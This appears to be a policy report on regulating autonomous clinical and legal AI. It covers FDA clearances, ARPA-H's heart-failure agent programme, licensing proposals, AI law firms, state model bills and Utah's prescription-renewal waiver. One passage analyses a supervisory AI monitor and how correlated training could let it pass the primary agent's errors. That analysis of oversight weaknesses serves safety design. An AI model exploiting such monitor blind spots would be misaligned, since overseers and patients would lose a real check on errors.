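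UpDoc's product is autonomous because no clinician reviews each new dose before the patient takes it, but it works only within a plan that a clinician has written. The software collects the inputs through conversation, and a fixed formula calculates the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers that the main danger is a misunderstood fact rather than an invented dose. If the software records a glucose reading of 115 as 150, a correct formula can still recommend too much insulin.

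The law firm McGuireWoods says the product uses large language models that interact with patients. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but does not name a model. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) presents the product's narrow scope and preset clinical limits as the direction the agency is taking.

UpDoc didn't need a trial like IDx-DR's. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable" and relies on software tests, studies of whether people could use the product safely, and UpDoc's similarity to an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. According to Innolitics, Stanford researchers had tested voice-based insulin management in a randomised trial, but the summary doesn't rely on that trial.

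That may be reasonable for a formula that a clinician has chosen. But it is a problem for any statute that accepts FDA authorisation as sufficient proof, because the FDA may authorise one product after a 900-person trial and another because it resembles an older product. A legislature could count only authorisations that rest on a prospective trial in patients and allow the software to perform the act without a clinician's review.

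### ADVOCATE

A federal programme called ADVOCATE is now trying to get FDA authorisation for a much more independent agent. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) invited bids for the programme in January 2026. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes an agent that would talk to patients with heart disease at any hour, interpret their records and data from wearable devices, and change their prescriptions itself. The agency told bidders in *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that "more automation is preferred."

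An amendment narrowed even this agent's field to heart failure, according to EverGlade's *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, explained in BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) that a technology needs an "intended use" before the FDA can authorise it.

In September 2026 ARPA-H chose UpDoc, Atman Health and Tempus AI to build competing versions of the agent. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M* (Pennic, 2026) reports that UpDoc will receive up to $9.2 million, with support from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. UpDoc's design again separates conversation from clinical authority. A rule system written by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the products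 independently.

ARPA-H wants the evidence in stages. In the first year, the agents must do no worse than cardiologists at diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy, using synthetic patient data. More than 85% of their actions and triage decisions must be appropriate, and their serious error rate must be below 5%. In the second year, evaluators will compare them with cardiologists again, using real patients or people playing patients. More than 95% of their actions and triage decisions must then be appropriate, and their serious error rate must be below 3%. These are conditions for continued funding, and the FDA may require more or less.

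The list of requirements gives no non-inferiority margin and leaves unclear whether the 3% refers to decisions, conversations or patients. If it refers to decisions, an agent that made 20 decisions a year for each of 1,000 patients could make almost 600 serious errors a year and still meet the standard. IDx-DR would miss 15 cases in 1,000 people, but the disease it detects usually leaves time for another test, whereas a patient with heart failure can become dangerously ill within days of a wrong dose.

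Stanford University is building the programme's main protection, a supervisory AI system that would check the first system's outputs in real time and send doubtful ones to a clinician. ARPA-H says it wants to move beyond having clinicians approve each output. By the end of the second year, the supervisory system must be more than 95% successful at judging the first system's accuracy.

Suppose the first agent makes 30 serious errors in 1,000 decisions. A supervisor that recognised 95% of both good and bad decisions would let one or two of the errors through and stop nearly 50 sound decisions for a clinician to check. That would be a manageable workload and a large gain in safety. However, the calculation assumes that the first agent's errors are no harder for the supervisor to recognise than other errors. ARPA-H requires the two systems to be developed and trained separately for this reason,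 but it also excludes proposals to build a foundation model from scratch. If both teams start from the same commercial model, or from models with similar training, the supervisor may approve the first agent's errors.

In the final 15 months, health systems will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and count hospital admissions, emergency visits, serious adverse events and deaths from heart disease. This is a better test of a conversational agent than any score for appropriateness, because it doesn't require experts to agree on the right answer. Fewer deaths or hospital admissions would matter more than whether some cardiologists would have chosen another drug.

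But the developers must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, when these large studies will only be starting. UpDoc's plan also includes clinical trials under an FDA exemption for experimental devices, which could supply some evidence from real patients before then. The FDA could wait for the randomised results, but if it authorises an agent without them, a state that treats device authorisation as its threshold would let the agent change prescriptions before anyone knew whether its patients did better than those under ordinary care.

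## Licensing AI systems as practitioners

The general models behind agents like ARPA-H's could also advise heart-failure patients about diabetes or interpret their scans, but device law treats each of these as a separate intended use. Two groups of researchers think this is the wrong way to regulate a system with such broad abilities, and would instead license it much as states license clinicians.

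*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) objects to device review on three grounds, summarised in *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025). The FDA expects a device to have a narrow stated use, but nobody can list in advance everything a general model might do. Its review assumes a fixed algorithm, while developers keep changing their models. It also assumes that one manufacturer controls the product, though one company may build a model that another adapts and a third extends with plug-ins.

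In an editorial on the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose products. Devices that only check for diabetic retinopathy could therefore remain under FDA regulation.

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, appeared in JAMA in April 2026. It is more ambitious than the work of Bressman's group, who had written that letting AI practise independently "may still be a stretch". Because there are too few doctors, Bergman's group wants a licence for agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Alon Bergman told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that software that helps doctors work faster can't make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians,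 since the supply of doctors still limits how many patients can be treated.

### From examination to licence

Both groups start with an exam. Bressman and his colleagues propose "AI national board examinations" that would test a model on predefined competencies, according to a table that Penn LDI reproduces. A human candidate needs an accredited degree as well as an exam pass. Software would need no equivalent of the degree, so the regulator would judge how the model performs, not how its developer trained it.

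Bergman's group would require the software to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors take, and to pass any relevant specialty exams. This is stricter than the rule for people, many of whom score below the median and still become doctors. But it wouldn't exclude many serious applicants. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score in 2023, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Today's leading models would very probably beat the median.

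The software would then practise under supervision. Bressman and his colleagues would send it to an "AI residency" at nationally accredited centres, which would be health systems with expertise in AI. Bergman would have it work in the clinic that intends to use it, where clinicians would review its decisions on a set number of patients.

Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians, so doctors elsewhere would have to do the reviewing remotely. A teaching hospital has plenty of supervisors, but its patients may live ten minutes from a laboratory, and advice to "get a blood test tomorrow" works better for them than for someone who lives two hours away. Bergman warns against relying on results from elsewhere. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts dangerous reactions to infection, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good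 performance on a hospital's own patients.

A system that passed the residency would receive a licence listing its approved functions, the patients it may treat and how much autonomy it has for each function. Bressman and his colleagues borrow this from the rules for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who need more supervision for some tasks than for others. Each hospital would then choose which of the licensed functions to allow, as it already does with a surgeon's procedures, and could switch the system off if it missed local quality thresholds. For lower-risk functions, where the system had more autonomy, its developer would become liable for mistakes instead of the supervising clinician and the hospital.

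The licence Bergman proposes would cover a defined scope in one setting and expire after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it. It might let the software take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. That is a cautious start for a plan meant to make up for a shortage of doctors, because a patient at the rural clinic who needed a new drug would still have to wait for a clinician.

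Bressman told Medscape that the most important part may be oversight after release, which he doesn't consider a strength of the FDA. His group would make each system retake updated tests every year and report measures of its clinical performance. A board would investigate complaints and could put a system on probation, order its developer to patch it, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list disciplined models and the plans to correct them.

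These rules require more of software than states require of doctors. The Health Care Blog points out that physicians face few requirements to report how many patients they see or of what type, let alone what happens to them. The extra reporting is hard to object to, though, because software can produce most of the records automatically.

### Who would grant it

Bressman and his colleagues would prefer to create a federal digital licensing board. Failing that, they would divide the work among existing bodies. The FDA would assess systems before release, so that developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle discipline, and a federal body would keep their standards consistent.

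Bergman's group wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services. The office, funded by developers' fees, would certify autonomous systems against benchmarks set with help from specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programmes. Its certificates would bind the states, but the states would still control scope of practice and supervision. A state might therefore have to accept that a system was competent but could still require a doctor's signature on every prescription.

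Companies that sell clinical agents are lobbying for a national licence too, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. A national licence would spare them a separate approval in each state, but one mistaken approval would expose patients in all 50 states to the system.

Rittenberg and her co-authors doubt that medical boards could easily acquire the expertise to judge AI. The boards' national federation has set up a workgroup to draft recommendations for them, especially on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision, according to the New York State Education Department (2026). In slides, Utah state officials list the lack of any framework for competency, scope or oversight as a gap.

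The FDA has since taken up part of the idea. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October. The agency is considering a competency assessment, described in its press release as "inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated". A manufacturer would first run benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance across different populations. It would then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, for example by running the software silently alongside ordinary care. The software might be compared with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice", which is close to Bergman's standard but applied to clinical work as well as exam questions.

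In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks these steps are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. The paper isn't draft guidance, and the FDA took no position on whether it has the legal power to do this. If the agency went ahead, device authorisation would include much of what the two groups want from a licence, but not permission to practise under state law or a disciplinary board that could revoke that permission.

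### What an exam leaves out

A medical exam can test only a small part of what a doctor needs to know. Examiners might ask which drug to give for heart failure, but they won't test whether the candidate would notice that the file in front of her belongs to a different patient with the same name. They can leave this out because almost anyone who can answer the first question would notice.

An AI model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another, so a good score on one task is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for a doctor. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, calls this the "fragile frontier" in *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). He wants regulators to design tests for AI instead of adapting board exams. He also warns against requiring software to be perfect, since doctors make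 mistakes all the time.

McCoy's objection threatens the main argument for licensing. Bressman and his colleagues want to avoid clearing a general model one use at a time, but their licence would also list approved functions and populations. Licensing saves work only if success at some functions is good evidence of success at others. If it isn't, the board has to test each function separately, and the licence amounts to device clearance for a long list of uses, with better follow-up. A board could check whether success carries over by testing a system on clinical tasks that its developer hadn't been told about and measuring how well its scores on the announced tasks predicted the results.

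Bressman largely concedes the point about exams. Five months after the proposal appeared, he wrote that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants tests aimed at the particular weaknesses of generative models, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the user and giving different answers to the same question. Such tests would be an improvement, but examiners can only write them for weaknesses they know about. His view also conflicts with Bergman's first step, which relies on the kind of exam that Bressman now discounts.

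Both groups can reply that the exam is only the first step. Supervised practice is the better safeguard, because real patients bring problems that no examiner would think of. But it is unlikely to reveal rare failures unless it covers a very large number of consultations. If clinicians review 500 consultations and find no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about six in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a new doctor who saw 3,000 patients would make 18 serious mistakes in a year, while software used by a million patients would make 6,000.

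Better evidence is also more practical to collect for software because it can be copied. No hospital could make a trainee complete 10,000 reviewed consultations before her first job, but the results of a trial that size would apply to every copy of a model. If the trial found no serious mistakes, the upper limit on their rate would fall to about three in 10,000, or 300 in a million. A regulator that based the trial's length on a human residency would give up one of the main advantages of testing software.

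Those results apply only to the system that the clinicians reviewed, and a developer can change every copy overnight. Bressman and his colleagues criticise the FDA for reviewing a product only once when it keeps changing. An annual test has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because an update in February could introduce a fault that the next test wouldn't find until December. Hospitals' own monitoring might catch it sooner.

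### What holds the licence

When a state licenses a doctor, the same person passes the exam, treats the patient and faces any punishment from the board, but with software these roles may be split among three different entities.

Suppose one company trains a general model, and a second turns it into a prescribing service by adding instructions, a drug database and a connection to patients' records. A clinic buys the service, which then prescribes penicillin to a woman who is allergic to it, because the clinic stores allergies in a part of the record that the service doesn't read. The model's output was correct for the data it received. If the licence belongs to the model, suspending the licence would shut down every other medical product built on that model, even though most of them may be safe.

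If a board licenses a particular version of a model, the test results describe exactly what the licence covers. But if the developer replaces its model every three months and the residency takes six, every version will be out of date before it qualifies. A board also can't fine a version, and if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the board may find it hard to identify anyone who controls it.

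Trang (2025) reports in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* that Bressman and his colleagues propose giving the developer a licence for the base model. A developer has money and a reputation to lose, and it remains in place after the model is updated. But the company that trained the model in the penicillin example had no control over the connection to the records. Bressman and his colleagues criticise device law for assuming a single responsible manufacturer, and licensing the base model doesn't entirely solve that problem.

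Bergman puts more weight on the setting where patients encounter the software. He told Penn LDI that a federal review of frontier models would show little about their safety in medicine because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." The FDA's discussion paper similarly proposes to evaluate the finished product that people use. A clinic knows who its patients are and can decide when a human takes over. But a small clinic can't audit a large model, and if a thousand clinics each had to run a full trial, the rural ones that most need the software would probably be the last to get it.

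Two model bills for state legislatures, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) and ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, treat an AI clinical service as a new kind of health care provider.

The company that assembles and controls the finished service seems the best choice to hold the licence. The licence could name the exact configuration that passed the tests, and each clinic could confirm that the service works with its own records and patients. Aviation regulators similarly certify an aircraft's design separately from the airline that flies it. In the penicillin example, a board could stop the service at that clinic and order the second company to look for the same gap everywhere else, while leaving the first company's model in use.

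### Garfield.Law

On 14 March 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed Garfield.Law, a firm that relies mainly on software to do its work. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A plumber with an unpaid invoice can upload it, and the software checks whether he has a claim, drafts the letters and prepares the court papers. A polite reminder to the debtor cost £2 at launch, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

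The SRA spent eight months examining the firm. The software may not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and it needs the client's approval for each step. The SRA also required closer monitoring during the launch phase. Like any English law firm, this one must have insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. The conditions the SRA announced do not include a maximum error rate.

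The licence is much broader than the product. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that Garfield may also do probate work and administer oaths, but it lists only general licence terms, so a client who consulted it wouldn't learn about the ban on case law. The register names Philip Young as head of both legal practice and finance. He is also the firm's co-founder and chief executive, so the person who answers for the software's mistakes has a lot to gain from its success.

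A lawyer still checks the documents that Garfield's language models write, so Garfield isn't autonomous AI. Young began by checking them all himself and planned to check only a sample once he was confident in the system. In *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), he said that his lawyers now seldom need to change anything and that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Emanuel and Khosla make the same argument about doctors, but a low rate of corrections is as ambiguous in a law firm as in a clinic.

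Garfield's published results don't settle the matter either, because they don't show how often the software drafted a bad letter or turned away a good claim. Users have started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. In 2026 the firm won its first trial, in which a freelance consultant recovered £7,000. Garfield prepared the case and a human barrister argued it.

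A Channel 4 documentary compared Garfield with a trainee solicitor on a builder's claim for £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that the trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which documents were whose, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. The builder said he would choose the AI. One claim can't establish which is better, but his answer suggests that some clients will accept weaker work at a ninth of the price.

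Licensing the firm also avoids the question of whether software can practise, because the firm and a named professional are legally doing the work. When a court ruled in Mazur that unauthorised people could only support a qualified lawyer in conducting litigation, Young replied that Garfield's software isn't a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so can't conduct litigation at all. Utah's definition of medical practice refers to acts "by an individual", so the same argument could be made there.

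In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration cases entirely through technology. It applies fixed rules where the law depends on objective criteria, and flags questions of judgement for a human, such as whether an applicant is credible. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reported in November that LawFairy's first consumer client to complete a case, a Swiss national, got a UK visa. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, told Thomas that complaints systems may not be ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

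The regulator and the profession still hold people responsible. The SRA issued a warning note on AI in August (Cox, 2026, *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*), and the Law Society said solicitors remain accountable when they use AI (Law360, *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*).

A medical board could copy the arrangement by licensing a company and requiring a named physician to answer for its software. But it would need much stronger evidence about the software than the SRA has published, because a patient who receives the wrong dose usually assumes it is right, whereas someone who receives a mistaken demand for £4,500 has good reason to look for the error and can dispute it before paying.

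## A new class of provider created by state statute

The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, has drafted a state law that would license companies to practise medicine through software. A fully licensed company could diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a doctor approving or answering for each decision. Cicero published the first version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, in January 2026 and a revised one, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, on 17 August. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a member's draft with almost the same clauses as the August version. ALEC's task force and board would have to approve the draft before it became official policy.

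### The case for opening the market

Cicero argues that regulators worry about the harm a new product might do and overlook the harm of going without care. It calls shortages and long waits "present harms, not hypothetical ones". For a man with untreated high blood pressure whose nearest clinic has stopped accepting patients, software might prevent a stroke even if it chose a slightly worse drug than a good doctor would. Cicero also thinks doctors shouldn't control whether patients get that option, because doctors have an economic interest in limiting competition.

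The access argument is a strong one for admitting software before it matches doctors, but the draft doesn't follow it. The draft compares software with a competent human provider, so a product that was better than nothing but worse than a doctor should fail. A company whose product passes can treat anyone in the state, including people who already have good doctors. A statute based on the access argument would accept weaker software, but only for patients with no alternative.

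### Who needs a licence

Cicero calls the licence holder an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider" and defines it as a "corporate or legal entity". Whether a company needs the licence depends on its software's role and the patient's condition. Informational software gives facts without suggesting what to do. Advisory software suggests a diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to a clinician or the patient. Supervised autonomous software acts while a licensed person can intervene, and fully autonomous software acts without anyone having to look at the case.

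| Condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | No licence | Licence only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No licence | Licence if it replaces a clinician's judgement | Licence | Licence |

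The draft's exemption for advisory software is broad. Cicero complains on its web page *The AI Clinical Services Act* that consumer health apps have "zero oversight" and promises to fix this. But under the draft, a chatbot that told a woman with diabetes which drug to ask for would need no licence, because the decision would formally be hers, though it would need one if it sent the prescription to a pharmacy itself.

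The tiers determine who needs a licence, but they don't require stronger evidence for more dangerous work. Fully autonomous software needs the same grade of licence whether it recommends vaccines or treats heart attacks. The regulator could set a higher standard for heart attacks but wouldn't have to.

The only drugs the draft statute excludes are controlled substances, such as opioids, and it has no list of permitted drugs. Otherwise, the software may do whatever fits its licence, the accepted standard of care, and the uses and test results the company submitted, so the company proposes most of the software's scope of practice.

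### What a company has to prove

A company needs malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's. The draft suggests cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, and the August version adds that the cover should reflect how many patients the software serves. The company also needs a bond of at least $50,000 and background checks on anyone who owns 10% or more of it. If its software acts autonomously, with or without supervision, it must appoint a physician as medical director. The director oversees its safety procedures but doesn't automatically become liable for its mistakes.

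The clinical standard sets no numerical threshold. The regulator must publish benchmarks ensuring that the software's accuracy and safety "meet or exceed the performance of a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". These benchmarks "may include" error rates, results for different groups of patients and outcomes in practice, but need not. The Cicero Institute requires no trial, minimum number of cases or non-inferiority margin. Courts use the idea of a prudent provider to judge whether a doctor was negligent in a particular case. Such a provider has no known error rate, so the regulator would have to choose a group of real doctors and measure theirs.

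In January, the benchmarks applied only to applications for full autonomy or a full licence. The August version improves on this by requiring every applicant to meet them. But software that the FDA has cleared for the same use is "automatically eligible" for a licence, although the state can add conditions. UpDoc's insulin product, which the FDA cleared without a clinical study, would therefore qualify. Companies without FDA clearance can also apply if federal law allows them to operate.

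The regulator has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, with a 30-day extension if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review. If the regulator misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it meets the requirements. By comparison, the regulator of English solicitors spent eight months examining Garfield.Law, whose software only collects small debts. A deadline is reasonable because a slow regulator can bankrupt a start-up. But when the regulator misses it, the state could refund the application fee or let the company go to court, instead of allowing software that nobody has finished examining to treat patients.

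Under another clause, services are "presumed authorized unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified". This favours the software that researchers have studied least, because nobody has data on the risks of an untested product. The benchmark clause, by contrast, requires the company to demonstrate good performance. If the regulator refused a licence for lack of evidence, a court might have to decide which clause prevailed.

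### Six votes to restrict

In the Cicero Institute's January draft, a new 11-member board would run the system. Its members would be a physician, a nurse, a pharmacist, a psychologist, a hospital representative, an ethicist, a member of the public and four experts in fields such as AI, engineering and health administration. In the August version, the head of the state's licensing division makes the decisions, and a nine-member board of four licensed health professionals, four experts and one member of the public gives advice. In both versions, the governor appoints the board members and can remove them at any time without giving a reason.

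The board's main power is to block restrictions. Under the August version, the division head can loosen a rule without a vote, but she needs the agreement of six of the nine members to adopt a rule, benchmark or general licence condition that "materially restricts" what licensees may do or creates a "new material barrier to market entry". To adopt one, she must also show in writing that there is substantial evidence of a risk to patients and that no milder measure would address it.

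The four experts could therefore block a restriction that every clinician and the public member supported. The January draft was similarly lopsided, since a restriction needed eight of the 11 votes, while a rule that loosened the requirements could pass with four votes at a meeting of six members.

The January vote applied only to rules, so adding benchmarks was a significant change. The draft leaves the error rate to the division head but makes it hard for her to set a strict one. If she wanted to license only renewal software that stopped at least 95% of unsafe requests, a company whose product stopped 90% could call this benchmark a new barrier to entry, and four members could prevent her from adopting it.

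Cicero defends the two-thirds rule as a way to base decisions on "safety data, not professional turf wars". Professional boards do sometimes protect their members' incomes, which is one reason antitrust law limits them. But health professionals hold only four of the nine seats, so they couldn't pass a protectionist rule on their own even if a simple majority were enough. The August version doesn't guarantee that any of them is a physician. Even without the two-thirds rule, the requirement for written evidence would make it harder to disguise self-interest as concern for safety.

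AI companies could also try to influence the board. Neither version bars the four experts from having financial ties to the companies they oversee, although a state's general ethics laws might. Requiring a simple majority and written evidence both to tighten a rule and to loosen it would be fairer.

The two-thirds rule doesn't prevent the division head from suspending a single dangerous product.

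### Provisional practice

A new licence is provisional unless the company already holds a full licence in a state with similar rules. During the provisional period, which Cicero calls a sandbox, the regulator may restrict the software to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients. It may also require doctors to check a set number of decisions before the software acts alone. These limits are optional, so a fully autonomous service could treat its first patient without a doctor's involvement.

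The January draft limited the provisional period to two years unless the board and company agreed to extend it. The August version makes two years the minimum, though a company with good results can apply to finish early. The company must also show that its software performs at least as well as humans within its scope. But the August version sets no maximum, so software that never met this standard could presumably keep a provisional licence until the regulator acted. It also drops the January option of a full licence with permanent limits on places or patient numbers.

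Even during the provisional period, patients can bypass those limits if they consent and a physician attests that they meet one of six criteria, such as having several chronic conditions or being unable to see a clinician in time. If the regulator capped a service at 500 patients while checking for problems, the company could still treat many more of the sickest people in the state. This clause could help patients with no other source of care, but they would first need to find a physician to attest that they qualify. The draft doesn't require that physician to be independent of the company.

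### When the licence can end

The regulator may suspend a licence, but doesn't have to, if data show "model drift" (a change in the software's performance over time) or worse safety outcomes. The draft doesn't specify how much worse the outcomes must be. The regulator can also suspend or revoke a licence if the company breaks the law or its software falls below the standard of care.

Companies must report their software's performance every year. They must also report deaths, serious injuries and near misses, but the draft sets no deadline for these reports. A company that closes or loses its licence has 72 hours to transfer patients' data.

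Investigators may also struggle to find out why the software made a mistake. The January draft required companies to keep a copy of every version of the software for two years so that the state could rerun a past decision. The August version exempts parts the company can't access, including general-purpose language models supplied by another firm. The company can't copy those parts itself, but a state could require it to use only suppliers that promise to preserve old versions.

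### Payment and sales

In its *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026), Cicero told companies that the bill would turn clinical AI from a "cost center" into a billable service. Insurers couldn't refuse to cover a necessary service solely because licensed software had provided it. The January draft also required the state insurance commissioner to make autonomous services eligible for reimbursement. The August version leaves the details to the commissioner and explicitly doesn't require insurers to cover any particular benefit.

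Payment would normally depend on results or be a fixed amount per patient. This is sensible, because a company paid per prescription could have its software write thousands a day. But if the fixed amount also had to cover tests, the company would earn more when its software ordered fewer.

A state would have to pay the whole cost for patients on Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance programme for people with low incomes, until federal officials agreed to contribute. That could limit access for some of the people Cicero most wants to help.

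Both versions ban advertising during a consultation, but the August version drops two other limits on selling that were in the January draft. One prohibited software from nudging patients towards a drug purely for profit. The other required a company that recommended an affiliated pharmacy or specialist to offer at least two independent alternatives where possible. Under the August version, the company must still disclose the financial connection and have an objective reason for its preference.

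### Iowa and Idaho

Legislators introduced versions of the January draft in two states in March 2026. Iowa's, *House Study Bill 766* (2026), keeps the two-thirds rule and the ban on nudging, and sets a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation per day. It also makes some of Cicero's weaker clauses worse. Companies would report deaths and injuries in their annual reports, so the board might not learn of a death for months. Patients who met one of the special criteria could bypass any limit on a licensee, including a requirement that doctors check the software's decisions. Cicero's text lets them bypass only limits on location and patient numbers.

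Iowa's bill also has a gap that probably comes from misreading Cicero's table. The bill requires a licence for supervised software that treats conditions that are "both chronic and noncritical" or both critical and time-sensitive. An ordinary ear infection fits neither category, so software that treated one under supervision would apparently need no licence.

Iowa House lawmakers advanced the bill on 24 March, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Only a Cicero lobbyist spoke in favour of it. Dennis Tibben, representing the Iowa Independent Physician Group, wanted a person with medical training to serve as "a safety check", especially while the models are so new. *IA HSB766* (2026), on the legislative tracker BillTrack50, lists no stage beyond committee.

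Idaho's *House Bill 945* (2026) was introduced on 25 March and then went to the House Business Committee. The legislature lists no later action. Parrish Miller of the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which favours free markets, raised the opposite objection. In his analysis, also titled *House Bill 945* (2026), he gave the bill a score of −6 because it would create a new board, fees, fines of up to $10,000 per violation and barriers to entering the market.

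No state appears to have enacted a version of the bill by December 2026. Cicero's August revision uses an existing licensing division, and Cicero also offers a version with no governing board. These changes partly answer Miller's complaint about new bureaucracy but don't address Tibben's concern about the lack of a human check.

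## Staged trials under a temporary waiver

Cicero's bill would set permanent rules for autonomous software before anyone has much experience with it. Utah instead grants temporary waivers to gain that experience first, and expects to write permanent rules later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which negotiates the waivers, says their main purpose is to gather evidence about whether and how a rule should change.

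The argument for staged trials is that a legislature writing a standard today would have to guess. It might require software to agree with doctors 99% of the time without knowing how often two doctors agree with each other. A bad guess does less harm in a temporary waiver, which covers one company and expires. Banta reported in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (2026) that Utah's lawmakers expect to pass new AI rules. They most need to learn from the waivers how safely the software works when no doctor checks its decisions first.

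### How a company gets a waiver

Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 through SB 149. The office opened that July, according to Government Technology, and can consider AI products in any industry. TechBuzz News (2024) reported the office's first agreement, for an ElizaChat app that schools could offer teenagers to improve their mental wellness. The office has also approved a Dentacor tool that helps diagnose dental problems from X-rays, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

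The office can suspend a rule only if the agency that enforces it also signs. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two one-year extensions. Before 30 November each year, the office reports its findings to the legislature and recommends changes to the law.

An applicant first submits a proposal of two to ten pages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. If the office is still interested, the applicant writes a second proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience assess. The applicant then gives the office its insurance policy, its customer agreements and a working version of the product to test, before the two sides settle the final terms.

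The office doesn't require a satisfactory answer to every question on its scoring sheet, and it generally accepts "concrete commitments" to add safeguards later. Adding a patient survey later is reasonable, but a check for dangerous drug combinations should work before the first patient uses the system.

Once a product is in use, the company reports to the office every month. The office also expects a public report every quarter comparing how often reviewers disagree with the software and how often they disagree with each other. If doctors disagreed with the software on 9% of renewals, that would look bad if they disagreed with each other on 2%, but quite good if they disagreed with each other on 10%.

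### What Doctronic may do

Doctronic and Utah signed their agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, lets the software renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug or change a dose. The formulary has about 190 drugs for conditions such as asthma, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances.

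Lisinopril is on the list, so the 34-year-old woman who wants another three months' supply could use the service. She opens an account, proves her identity through an outside verification company, and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name matches hers. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, for a newer prescription from her doctor with a different dose. If it finds one, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

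Otherwise the software asks her why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4. The pharmacist can see that software issued the prescription and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a human at any point.

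The software also has to escalate complicated cases and conflicting information. But the agreement's list of questions doesn't include pregnancy, the one fact that should stop this woman's renewal. The list does cover new medical events, so a good program would ask about pregnancy anyway. The state has left it to the company to decide whether to ask.

To make all this legal, the licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed prescribing. It makes a similar promise to the doctor whose name appears on the prescription, provided she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient. The office describes this doctor as the accountable practitioner behind every order, but once the software acts alone, she may never see the request. Patients can still sue, but the agreement removes the threat to her licence, which is much of what critics hope to gain from a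 named doctor.

### From 250 patients to a monthly sample

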